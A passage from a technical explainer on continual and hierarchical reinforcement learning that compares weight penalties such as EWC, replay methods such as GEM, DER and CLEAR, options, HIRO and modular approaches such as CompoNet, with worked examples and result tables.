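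Some methods compromise between the two versions. K-FAC, an approximation that *FedFit* (2026) uses for a different purpose, keeps a compressed record of how weights within a layer interact and ignores interactions between layers. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) cites the method "Rotate your networks", which changes the coordinates before applying the penalty. In the two-weight model, using the sum and difference of the weights as coordinates would make the matrix diagonal, so the shortcut would lose no information.

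The estimate of F can also be wrong. F is defined using answers drawn from the model's own predictions, but a common shortcut uses the correct answers from the training data instead. At (1, 1) the two-weight model makes no error on task A, so with the correct answers every slope is zero, and the shortcut gives an F of zero and no protection. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) warns that the shortcut can be a poor guide to curvature, and that the choice of estimate can substantially change how EWC behaves.

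### Early results with weight penalties

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC in 2016 on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. An ordinary network forgot the first task when it began the second. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors, whereas earlier methods had managed two at most.

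In the second test, an agent trained on ten Atari video games in turn, returning to some of them several times. The researchers scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, and added up the scores. The total stayed below 1 without EWC. With EWC, the agent learned to play several games, but it scored lower than ten separate networks, one for each game.

Besides the penalty, the Atari agent had a module for recognising the current game, some weights specific to each game, and a separate store of recent experience for each game, which it replayed during training. The result therefore does not show what EWC can do alone.

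Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the Fisher estimates by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. In one test, the noise changed the weights only in ways that, according to the estimates, should have had no effect. It did as much harm as noise that was smaller on the important weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant, and that this is probably its main limitation.

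Synaptic intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced in 2017, uses a similar penalty but measures importance during training. At each step, it multiplies the change in each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight to estimate how much the change reduced the loss. It sums these estimates over the task and divides by the square of the distance the weight moved. If the two-weight model moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in small steps, each weight accounts for half the fall in the loss and has an importance of 1. Because each weight again has only one importance value, w₂ would still stay at 1 during task B.

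### Copying the outputs of an older network

Another kind of regularisation constrains the network's outputs instead of its weights. In distillation, one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses an older copy of the same network as the teacher and records its outputs for the new task's examples before training starts. Training then penalises changes to those outputs while the network learns the new answers, so the method needs no old data.

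Its weakness is that the new examples may contain little information about the old task. In the two-weight model, the only new input is (1, 0), for which the old model returns 1. If copying that output counts as much as learning the new answer of 0, training stops at (0.5, 1), the same point diagonal EWC reached. Real networks often avoid this direct conflict by giving each task its own output units, but the new examples still provide no evidence about how the old model responds to inputs unlike them.

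LwF has done badly in recent tests on images. *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 22.6% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, even though the network was told which task each image came from. Backward transfer was −71 percentage points.

Progress and Compress, a method from 2018, combines distillation with EWC. It has two networks, an active one and a "knowledge base". The active network learns the new task and can use the features of the knowledge base, which does not change at this stage. The knowledge base then learns to reproduce the active network's outputs, while an EWC penalty protects what it learned earlier. The active network is then reused for the next task, so the system stays the same size however many tasks it learns. The method still requires knowing when each task ends.

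### How replay works

The simplest form of replay, called experience replay, repeats three steps:

1. **Store some examples.** The system keeps a fixed number of past examples and their correct answers in a buffer. If the buffer holds 200, the first 200 examples all go in. After that, the nth example enters with probability 200/n and replaces one at random. This method, called reservoir sampling, gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer, even if nobody knows how long the stream will be.
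2. **Mix old and new.** At each training step, the system takes a small batch of new examples and another from the buffer.
3. **Update the weights.** It adds the losses on the two batches and takes one gradient step to reduce the total.

In the two-weight model, the buffer needs to hold only task A's single example. Training on both tasks then ends close to (0, 2), as it did in the stability-gap example. The stored example pushes w₂ up as w₁ falls, a link between the weights that the diagonal penalty left out.

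*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a comparison of methods for classifying radar signals, also describes filling the buffer with an equal share of examples from each task. This suits systems that receive task labels, while reservoir sampling is better for telling apart classes from different tasks. Another method, iCaRL, selects examples whose average is close to that of their class, and combines replay with distillation.

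### Gradient Episodic Memory

A network that trains repeatedly on a few stored examples may fit those examples too closely. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore used the buffer differently in Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM). GEM uses the stored examples to check whether each step on the new task would worsen performance on an old one, but does not train on them directly.

Before each step, GEM calculates the slopes g for the new task and gₖ for the stored examples of each old task k. It requires

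g · gₖ ≥ 0 for every old task k

If this holds, a small step should not raise the loss on any old task, and GEM takes it unchanged. Otherwise, GEM replaces g with the closest set of slopes that meets every condition. If there is only one old task, A, and its condition fails, the replacement is

g − [(g · g_A) / (g_A · g_A)] g_A

In the two-weight model, the weights start at (1, 1), where task A's slopes are zero, so GEM does not restrict the first step. With a step size of 0.1, that step moves the weights to (0.9, 1), where, as calculated earlier, the two tasks' gradients conflict. GEM then changes task B's slopes from (0.9, 0) to (0.45, −0.45), which lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by the same amount. Later steps do the same until the weights reach (0, 1.9). This solves task B, but the output for task A is 1.9 instead of 2. The remaining error comes from the first step, because GEM stops an old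 loss from rising but does not try to reduce it.

In the 2017 test on 20 tasks of rotated digits, GEM reached an average accuracy of 0.89 after five passes over each task, with backward transfer of −0.02, compared with 0.61 and −0.11 for EWC. GEM's accuracy matched that of a network trained on all the tasks shuffled together. However, its buffer held 5,120 of the 20,000 training examples, about a quarter. GEM also has to compute a gradient for every earlier task at every step, so it slows down as the number of tasks grows.

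### Storing what the network used to answer

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, combined replay with distillation. Their method, Dark Experience Replay (DER), stores each example with the scores that the network gave to every class at the time. These scores contain more information than the correct answer. For a handwritten 2, they might show that the network also found it somewhat similar to a 3. The loss is

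L = L_new + α × average of ‖z − h(x)‖²

where x is a stored example, z holds its old scores and h(x) its current ones, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A variant called DER++ also stores the correct answers and adds the usual loss on them. This guards against old scores that were poor to begin with.

Buzzega and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, which they divided into five tasks of two classes each. After the last task, the network had to choose among all ten classes without knowing which task an image came from. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, for three buffer sizes. The results date from 2020 and do not represent the current state of the field.

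| Method | 200 images | 500 images | 5,120 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 44.8 | 57.7 | 82.5 |
| GEM | 25.5 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| iCaRL | 49.0 | 47.6 | 55.1 |
| DER | 61.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 |
| DER++ | 64.9 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

Training on all the classes together gave 92.2% accuracy. A network with no protection against forgetting reached 19.6%, about what it would score if it recognised only the last two of the ten classes. Synaptic intelligence, LwF and a version of EWC with a single running penalty all scored between 19.5% and 19.6%, so they made no visible difference. Buzzega and colleagues suggest that measures of a weight's importance go out of date as the network changes.

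Weight penalties did better when the classes stayed the same across tasks. On 20 tasks of digits with shuffled pixels, EWC scored 75.8%, compared with 72.4% for experience replay with 200 stored images and 40.7% for training with no protection against forgetting. Replay beat EWC when it stored 500 images, and DER++ beat both with only 200.

### Replay for agents

Replay is harder in reinforcement learning because the stored experience came from an older policy. Suppose an old policy often turned left at a junction and the current one rarely does. The stored rewards mostly come from turning left, so they are a poor guide to how well the current policy would do.

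*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem with a method called CLEAR. Half of each training batch is new experience and half comes from the buffer. For each stored action, CLEAR divides the probability that the current policy would take it by the probability under the policy that took it, and weights what happened next by the result. If the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, the weight is 0.2. A cap on the weights keeps a few unusual actions from dominating the update. CLEAR also penalises the agent if its choices or its estimates of future reward in replayed situations move away from the stored ones.

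In 2018, Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR on three tasks in a simulated 3D world. The agent practised the tasks in a repeating cycle, and the researchers measured its average reward over all of training.

| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, tasks in turn | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
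| CLEAR without the penalty for drifting | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |

CLEAR recovered most of what the ordinary network lost, and replay alone accounted for most of the gain. Rolnick and colleagues report that CLEAR did better than both EWC and Progress and Compress, although it used no information about the tasks or when they changed. But the agent returned to each task regularly, so this table gives little evidence about skills that go unused for a long time.

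Training on new experience remained important. When the researchers inserted a fourth task at different points in the cycle, CLEAR learned it equally well each time. An agent that trained only on its buffer did worse the later the task arrived, because the task made up a smaller share of the stored experience.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Replay still did better in most of the recent comparisons. In *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026), networks learned to recognise gestures from electrical signals in muscles. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points with replay and by 16.2 to 28.5 with EWC, which did little better than no protection. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026), EWC and synaptic intelligence did moderately well at forecasting but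 had larger errors than replay. Replay also beat EWC for a robot in *RECALL* (2026) and for language models in *SuRe* (2025).

The results for agents are similar. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent with PPO and measured backward transfer of −0.904. EWC reduced the forgetting but did not stop it, and changing the settings made no significant difference. A replay buffer helped an agent that used a different algorithm.

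*Layers Matter* (2026) found an exception on CIFAR-100, where EWC beat replay on a small network trained from scratch. EWC won whether the replay buffer held 500, 2,000 or 6,200 images. The largest buffer took up about as much storage as EWC needed on that network, so a lack of storage does not explain replay's loss. On two deep networks of a standard type, replay beat EWC at every buffer size.

Which replay method works best is less settled. In *Forget Less, Retain More* (2025), DER reached 33.6% on CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, against 21.6% for experience replay. *DuoCL* (2026) compared DER++ with experience replay on networks that learned online from a stream of images. Experience replay scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, including 44.9 to 36.6 on CIFAR-100 with the larger of two networks. One possible reason is that DER++ trains the network to copy its earlier scores, and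 scores recorded early in online training are poor targets.

Combining replay with a weight penalty gives mixed results. In *Layers Matter*, the combination with only 500 stored images did better on the small network than replay alone with any buffer size tested. In *Forget Less, Retain More*, adding EWC to experience replay raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 1.9 to 3.9 points on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

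### Practical objections

Privacy is the most serious objection to replay. A hospital may have to delete patient records after training, and then cannot replay them. *Layers Matter* points out that weight penalties still work in that case. Another option is generative replay, in which a second network learns to produce artificial examples of earlier tasks. *SPARS* (2026) still lists dependence on generated examples as a limitation where privacy rules are strict. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning for Generative AI*, describe systems that store a network's internal features instead of the raw data, which reduces the privacy risk but may not remove it.

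Storage is a weaker objection to replay. Kirkpatrick and colleagues dismissed replay in 2016 because the store would have to grow with the number of tasks, and Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, still rate its storage needs as high and those of regularisation as low. But EWC, a regularisation method, also has to store the old value and importance of every weight. For a network with 11 million weights, a common size in image experiments, this takes about 88 megabytes at four bytes per number, enough to hold more than 28,000 of the small images in CIFAR-10.

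A fixed buffer becomes less useful as the number of classes grows. Buzzega and colleagues tested a replay network on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With a buffer of 200 images, about one per class, it reached 8.5% accuracy, compared with 7.9% for a network with no protection against forgetting. With 5,120 images it reached 27.4%, still far below the 60.0% from training on all the classes together.

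Some methods also require the start and end of each task to be known. EWC calculates its penalty at the end of a task, LwF copies the network at the start of one, and GEM sorts its memory by task. A system can try to detect task changes itself, as the Atari agent did, and giving that agent the correct task labels improved its score only modestly. *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026) avoids the need for task boundaries by slowing learning on any weight that has recently changed a lot. This protection fades once the weight stops changing, so an old skill may end up unprotected.

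Experience replay, DER and CLEAR do not need to be told when one task ends and another begins. Buzzega and colleagues tested the first two without this information in 2020, on a stream of digits that rotated gradually while the classes changed abruptly. With the smallest buffer, experience replay reached 49.3% accuracy and DER 55.2%, compared with 19.1% for a network with no protection against forgetting.

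Tuning is a problem for the evidence as a whole. Researchers often run a method on the full sequence of tasks with many settings and report the best result, but a system in use goes through the sequence only once and cannot go back to try another setting. The best setting can also vary widely between benchmarks. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tuned EWC, the best penalty strength was 1 for CIFAR-100, 3 for shuffled digits and 1,000 for rotated digits.

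This objection applies less to methods that work with default settings. Buzzega and colleagues found that DER++ was stable with both of its penalty strengths at 0.5, and Rolnick and colleagues took most of CLEAR's settings from earlier work without tuning them further. A stricter test would be to choose the settings on a few early tasks and keep them fixed for the rest of the stream.

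## How does a hierarchical policy work?

In a hierarchical policy, the higher level chooses a skill or subgoal from time to time, while the lower level chooses every action. For example, when a robot crosses a building, the higher level might choose a doorway once per room, while the lower level moves the robot's joints many times a second. A flat policy chooses every action directly, without separate levels.

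### Why long tasks are hard for a flat policy

A hierarchical policy can speed up learning when reward is delayed. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor 20 steps long, with a reward only at the end, and learns by Q-learning with all its estimates starting at zero. The first run changes only its estimate for the last step, the next run changes the estimate for the step before that, and so on, so the reward takes 20 runs to affect the estimate for the first step. An agent that chooses among skills lasting four steps makes only five choices on the way and needs five runs. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, identifies this delay as the main drawback of flat methods, which choose each step separately, because information about future reward has to travel back along the whole path.

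The other difficulty is exploration. An agent that steps left or right at random 100 times typically ends up about 10 steps from where it started. If it keeps each choice for 10 steps, it typically ends up about 32 steps away. The kind of choice matters too. Random forces on a robot's joints mostly make it twitch, whereas random destinations move it around the room, provided the lower level can already make it walk.

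Hierarchy helps an agent learn a good policy, but does not make a better policy possible. If the agent can observe the full state, some flat policy is always at least as good as any hierarchical one.

### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the standard definition of a skill, which it calls an option. An option has a start set of states where it may begin, an internal policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a stopping rule β(s) that gives the probability of stopping in each state s. For a robot docking with its charger, the start set could be every state where the charger is in sight. The stopping rule would be 1 once the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger, and 0 otherwise. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between actions and longer skills in the same way.

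Options turn a Markov decision process into a semi-Markov decision process, in which each decision can take a different number of steps. This works because the reward an option collects, the state where it stops and the time it takes depend only on the option and the state where it started. Standard learning methods therefore still apply, with a small change to the discounting. When option o starts in state s and stops k steps later in state s′, Q-learning updates its estimate by

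Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

where α is the step size, r is the discounted reward collected along the way, and the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′.

Suppose an option lasts four steps, pays a reward of 1 on the last step, and leads to a state with value 2. With γ at 0.9, the reward is discounted to 0.9³ = 0.729, and the next state's value to 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.312. The target is their sum, 2.041. If the old estimate was 1 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is about 1.104.

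Sutton and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each room had two predefined options, one leading to each of its hallways. The researchers used a planning method that repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the states it can lead to. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with single actions spread correct values outwards from the goal by one cell per round. With the hallway options, every state had an accurate value after two rounds. Agents that learned by trial and error also reached the goal much sooner with the options, even in their first episode.

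When the goal was in the middle of a room, agents with only the hallway options did worse in the long run than those that could also use single actions. The hallway options led only to hallways, so agents limited to them reached the goal only when they happened to cross it on the way. Adding more options does not always help, because more choices can also make planning slower.

An agent can also stop an option early. While the option runs, the agent compares Q(s, o), the value of continuing, with V(s), the value of choosing again from the current state. Switching whenever V(s) is higher improves on a policy that always runs its options to the end.

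### MAXQ

The hallway options came with their internal policies already written. In Dietterich's MAXQ, the programmer only defines the subtasks, and the agent learns how to carry them out. Each subtask has a condition that ends it, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a "pseudo-reward" that scores the states in which it can end.

In the main example, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to collect a passenger and deliver them to one of four locations. The taxi receives a reward of −1 for every action and 20 for a delivery. The task consists of two subtasks, Get and Put, which both use a third, Navigate.

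MAXQ splits the value of each choice into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the expected reward from carrying out a, which may be a subtask or a single action, starting in state s. C(i, s, a) is the expected reward from completing the parent task i after a finishes. Suppose a taxi is three moves from its passenger, the destination is four moves further on, and each action has a reward of −1. Get takes three moves and a pick-up, so its value is −4. Completing the task takes four more moves and a put-down, and delivering the passenger adds a reward of 20, so C is 15. The value of the whole task is therefore 11. The value of Get splits in the same way, into −3 for Navigate and −1 for the pick-up.

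The split lets each subtask ignore details that don't affect it. The full problem has 500 states, but Navigate needs only the taxi's square and its target, which have 100 combinations. Get and Put can also share what the agent learns about navigation. In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than flat Q-learning when its subtasks ignored irrelevant details.

A badly chosen hierarchy can rule out the best policy, whatever the learning method. MAXQ can also miss the best policy because it guarantees only that each subtask is solved as well as possible given the smaller subtasks it uses. For example, an agent whose subtask is to leave a room may learn to use the nearest door, even if a door on the far side would make the whole journey shorter. The programmer can prevent this by choosing pseudo-rewards carefully, but that takes more work.

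### Managers that set subgoals

In other designs, the higher level learns to set its own subgoals. Dayan and Hinton proposed the first of these, feudal reinforcement learning, in 1993. It has several levels, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes each as using a more abstract view of the state than the one below. The lower levels never receive the reward from the environment, only a reward for achieving the subgoals set by the level above.

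*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adapted the idea to neural networks, with one manager and one worker. The manager's subgoal is a direction in the network's learned description of the state. The worker's reward depends on the cosine similarity between that direction and the change in the description. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. A worker can follow a direction from almost anywhere, but may be unable to reach an arbitrary location. The tests used a water maze and Atari games, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

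*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduces HIRO, a method whose subgoals are easier to interpret. The higher level sets a target change in the robot's observed position and posture, and the lower level's reward is the negative of the remaining distance to that target. If a robot at position 2 receives the subgoal +5, its target is 7. After it moves to position 3, the subgoal becomes +4 and the reward is −4. The lower level can therefore start learning before the robot has ever completed the task.

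HIRO trains both levels together using replay, but old records become misleading for the higher level because the lower level keeps changing. For example, an untrained controller told to move five metres forward might drift two metres to the left. The record then links the subgoal "forward" with ending up on the left, which is no longer true once the controller has learned to walk.

HIRO replaces the old subgoal in the record with one that fits what the robot did. It compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that occurred, and eight random variations on that change. For each candidate, it works out what the current lower level would do in the recorded states, then keeps the one whose actions come closest to the recorded actions. In the example, it would probably choose a subgoal near "two metres left".

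Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO in 2018 on a simulated four-legged robot, again called the ant. After ten million steps, its average success rate over ten runs was 99% in a maze, 92% when it had to push a block out of the way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a gap and cross over it. A flat policy made almost no progress. Neither did a version with the main features of FeUdal Networks, which the researchers built themselves because the original code was not available. HIRO's simpler subgoals therefore worked better on these tasks, but the comparison is little evidence of how well FeUdal Networks would do on the tasks they were designed for.

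The correction clearly helped on the two tasks with blocks, but HIRO often did well without it on the others. Training the lower level first and then freezing it removes the problem of outdated records. This worked better on a simple task of collecting apples, but worse on the harder tasks, where the ant needed to learn new movements as it reached new places.

Hindsight relabelling, another way to relabel old records, treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. In *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023), both hindsight relabelling and HIRO's method sped up learning in a U-shaped ant maze, and HIRO's did better.

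### Learning when to stop

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) presents a method that learns the options themselves from the reward for the main task, without subgoals. A "critic" estimates how valuable each option is, and an "actor" contains the options' internal policies, their stopping rules and the policy that chooses among them. The critic learns faster, so that its estimates can guide the slower changes to the options.

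Each internal policy learns to take actions with higher estimated values more often. The stopping rule depends on the option's advantage:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains that the advantage compares the value of the current option with the expected value of switching to a new one. Training makes the option less likely to stop in states where the advantage is positive and more likely to stop where it is negative.

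In practice, this often fails. Nachum and colleagues observed in their paper on HIRO that such methods tend to learn either options that stop after every step or a single option that runs for the whole episode, and in both cases the hierarchy is no longer useful.

The formula helps explain why options shrink. If the higher level always picks the best option, V(s) equals that option's value, so no option can have a positive advantage. Training can then make options more likely to stop, but never less likely. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives a more general reason. Single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally, so training for reward alone gives the agent no lasting incentive to keep longer options.

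A common remedy is the deliberation cost, introduced in *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017). It is the margin by which a new option must beat the current one to justify a switch. Suppose the current option is worth 4.8 and the best alternative is worth 5. The current option's advantage is −0.2, so training makes the agent more likely to stop it. Adding a deliberation cost of 0.5 brings the total to 0.3, so training makes the agent more likely to continue. If the cost is too large, the agent will never switch and one option will take over the whole task.

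Option-critic's options also have to learn basic movements, such as walking, from the task's reward alone. Nachum and colleagues tried several versions on the ant, and none performed reasonably well. They suggest this reliance on the task's reward was the main reason.

### Learning skills without a reward

An agent can also learn skills before it has a task. "Diversity is all you need" (DIAYN), from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, rewards it for learning skills that are easy to tell apart. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a random skill number z and acts according to it. A second network, the discriminator, tries to work out the number from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward in state s is

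log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and p is the probability of having drawn that skill in the first place. With ten equally likely skills, p is 0.1. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.8, the reward is log 8, or about 2.08. If it can do no better than chance, the reward is zero. Training also favours varied actions within each skill, which pushes the skills further apart.

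Simulated robots trained this way in 2018 learned to walk and jump. On several standard tasks, one of the skills solved the task without the agent ever having received that task's reward. Eysenbach and colleagues also combined the skills in a hierarchy to solve tasks with very rare rewards. However, skills that are easy to tell apart are not always useful. Ten skills that each take a robot to a different part of a room would score well but would not help it pick anything up.

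### Using a language model to choose subgoals

A language model can suggest subgoals using general knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to learn by trial and error. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentOWL, which uses a language model this way, and tests it on three Atari games and a simulated robot arm that stacks three coloured cubes.

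AgentOWL receives a list of goals in order of difficulty and learns an option for each. A new option can use any of the earlier ones. When the agent has no reliable option for its current goal, the language model picks a subgoal that the agent can already reach and that should help. The system then adds an option for getting from that subgoal to the current goal. If the goal is a stack of three cubes, the language model might pick a stack of two, so that the new option only has to place the last cube. The language model influences training, but the learned policies choose the options and actions.

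The agent also learns a world model that predicts which goals each option will achieve. The world model consists of short programs written by the language model, with weights fitted to the agent's experience. The agent first uses the world model to decide what to try, then gradually stops relying on it, so prediction errors need not limit the final policy.

AgentOWL has the same problem with a changing lower level as HIRO, but deals with it by not training the higher levels on episodes that used an option that was both poorly trained and unreliable. This is simpler than relabelling, but wastes some experience.

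Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that AgentOWL learned more skills from less data than the methods they compared it with. The results come from three runs per environment. They counted a skill as mastered once it succeeded in more than half of its last 100 attempts. They also chose and ordered the goals themselves, and gave the system a list of objects and their positions instead of camera images. A physical robot would need to recognise the objects first, and would usually need to succeed much more often.

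### Why hierarchy helps

A year after HIRO, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested why hierarchy helps in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* The higher level makes fewer decisions, and it chooses between meaningful destinations instead of forces on joints. These two differences might make training easier, or they might mainly improve exploration. The researchers used four ant tasks that involved mazes and movable blocks, with five runs of each method.

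To separate the two explanations, they trained a flat agent alongside HIRO. The flat agent got 30% of its training data from HIRO and the rest from its own experience, so it benefited from HIRO's exploration without using a hierarchy itself. It did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, a simple maze. It needed multi-step rewards to do this, which add up the rewards from several steps before each update. But a flat agent that used multi-step rewards and learned only from its own experience made almost no progress.

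The researchers then replaced HIRO's exploration with two simpler methods that had no higher-level policy. One switched at random between an agent trained on the task and another trained to reach random destinations. The other switched at random among five agents, all trained on the task. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Switching after several steps usually worked better than switching at every step, which supports the idea that exploration needs to persist in one direction.

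Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from exploration. They note that Jong, Hester and Stone reached a similar conclusion about options in 2008, using much simpler grid worlds, and found that replay accounted for most of the other benefits. Using separate networks still helped, however, as both HIRO and the simpler methods did worse when the researchers combined each method's networks into one.

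A later result suggests that hierarchy can do more than improve exploration. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller that changes the internal activity of a fixed, pretrained sequence model instead of choosing single actions. The controller had the highest initial success rate, which suggests better exploration. But the methods it was compared with also had high initial success rates and completely failed to improve on them. The paper concludes that longer-lasting actions also help an agent learn from its successes. The systems and tasks were too different for this result to overturn the 2019 findings, but it makes those findings harder to generalise.

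The 2019 experiments also used skills of fixed length and did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks. Transfer matters more to a lifelong learner, which may spend a long time learning a skill and need it again much later. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, which reports work done between 2018 and 2021, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) point out that an agent cannot easily reuse a skill tied to the details of one task. A robot that has learned to open a red door with one key needs to recognise what that situation has in common with a blue door and a different key. Their method describes each state by predictions of what will happen next, such as which events an action will cause. Skills learned from demonstrations in this form considerably sped up learning on new tasks.

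## Do hierarchies and modules prevent forgetting?

An agent can keep its old skills by storing them in separate modules and freezing them, which stops later training from overwriting them. But the store usually grows with the number of tasks, the agent has to choose the right skill at the right time, and a frozen skill can't adapt when the world changes. In a 2021 comparison on simulated robot tasks, a modular method beat both weight penalties and replay, but it relied on a label for the current task.

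Researchers have linked hierarchy to lifelong learning since the 1990s. Mark Ring set out the idea of continual learning in 1994, and in 1997 presented an agent called CHILD as a first step towards it. According to Meinert and colleagues, Ring saw learning as open-ended, with an agent building complex behaviour step by step from skills it already has.

### Why freezing works, and what it costs

In the two-weight model from earlier sections, the weights (1, 1) solved task A until training on task B changed them. Suppose we instead freeze those weights and give task B two new ones. Training on task B then can't affect the answer to task A.

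The model now has four weights, although (0, 2) would have solved both tasks with two. It also needs a way to choose which pair to use. For the input (1, 0), the frozen weights return 1 and the new ones return 0, and nothing in the input shows which answer is right. If a learned component makes this choice, that component can forget too. An agent might perfectly retain the skill of opening doors but no longer use it when it reaches a door. If task A changes so that the input (1, 1) should give 3, the frozen weights will still return 2.

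### Progressive networks and PackNet

Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, add a new network, called a column, for each task and freeze the earlier columns. The new column also receives the outputs of the old columns' hidden layers, so it can use features learned for earlier tasks.

The system grows quickly because each new column connects to every earlier one. Suppose each column has a million weights, and the connections between any two columns have another million. Ten tasks then require 10 columns and 45 sets of connections, or 55 million weights. A hundred tasks require 100 columns and 4,950 sets, or about 5 billion weights. Choosing a column also requires a task label.

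PackNet, from 2018, fits many tasks into one network of fixed size. For each new task, it works as follows:

1. **Train.** It trains the weights that no earlier task has claimed. The network can use the frozen weights of earlier tasks but can't change them.
2. **Prune.** It keeps a set share of the newly trained weights and removes the rest, which become available for later tasks.
3. **Retrain and freeze.** It trains the remaining weights again to make up for the pruning, then freezes them.
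4. **Record.** It stores a mask, which lists the weights that the task uses.

To return to an old task, the network applies that task's mask, which excludes the weights assigned to later tasks. The network doesn't grow, so it can run out of free weights. If 20 tasks each receive 5% of the weights, none are left for a 21st. *Continual World*, the 2021 robot benchmark, points out that the number of tasks must therefore be known in advance.

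Other methods try to add capacity only where a task requires it. Meinert and colleagues describe two such methods. Dynamically Expandable Networks add units when the error on a new task stays too high. A method by Veniat and colleagues searches for useful combinations of old and new modules, which reduced the number of extra weights per task in long sequences of related tasks. Both methods still require the start of each new task to be known.

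### Self-composing policies

In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024) slowed this growth by connecting modules through their outputs instead of their hidden layers. Their method, CompoNet, adds a policy module for each task and freezes the earlier ones. The new module receives the current state and the actions that every earlier module would choose in that state.

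The module first mixes the earlier outputs into a tentative one:

v = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Here φⱼ is the output of earlier module j, and the weights α add up to 1. An attention mechanism sets the weights according to the current state. A second attention mechanism gathers information from the earlier outputs and from v, and passes it to a small network called the internal policy. The output of this network is added to v.

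Suppose one old policy gives left a probability of 0.9 and right 0.1, and another gives left 0.2 and right 0.8. Weighting the two policies by 0.75 and 0.25 produces a tentative output of 0.725 for left and 0.275 for right. If the new task requires turning right, the internal policy can add −0.5 and +0.5, which changes the probabilities to 0.225 and 0.775.

The attention mechanisms need the same number of weights however many old policies they take as input, so every module after the first is the same size, and the total number of weights grows linearly with the number of tasks. In theory, running time grows quadratically, because the newest module needs the outputs of all the earlier ones, and each of those needs the outputs of the modules before it. In tests with up to 300 tasks, the measured time grew more slowly than that.

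Malagón and colleagues tested CompoNet on 20 simulated robot tasks, ten modes of the game Space Invaders, and seven modes of Freeway. Each task lasted a million steps, and they ran each method ten times. The table gives the average success rate over all tasks at the end of training, followed by forward transfer, which measures how much faster the agent learned than one starting from scratch.

| Method | Robot tasks | Space Invaders | Freeway |
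|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one network | 0.03 / −0.21 | 0.44 / 0.73 | 0.15 / 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning, with a copy saved after each task | 0.37 / −0.21 | 0.99 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.64 |
| Progressive networks | 0.41 / −0.04 | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.30 |
| PackNet | 0.24 / −0.67 | 0.63 / 0.36 | 0.51 / 0.31 |
| CompoNet | 0.42 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.80 |

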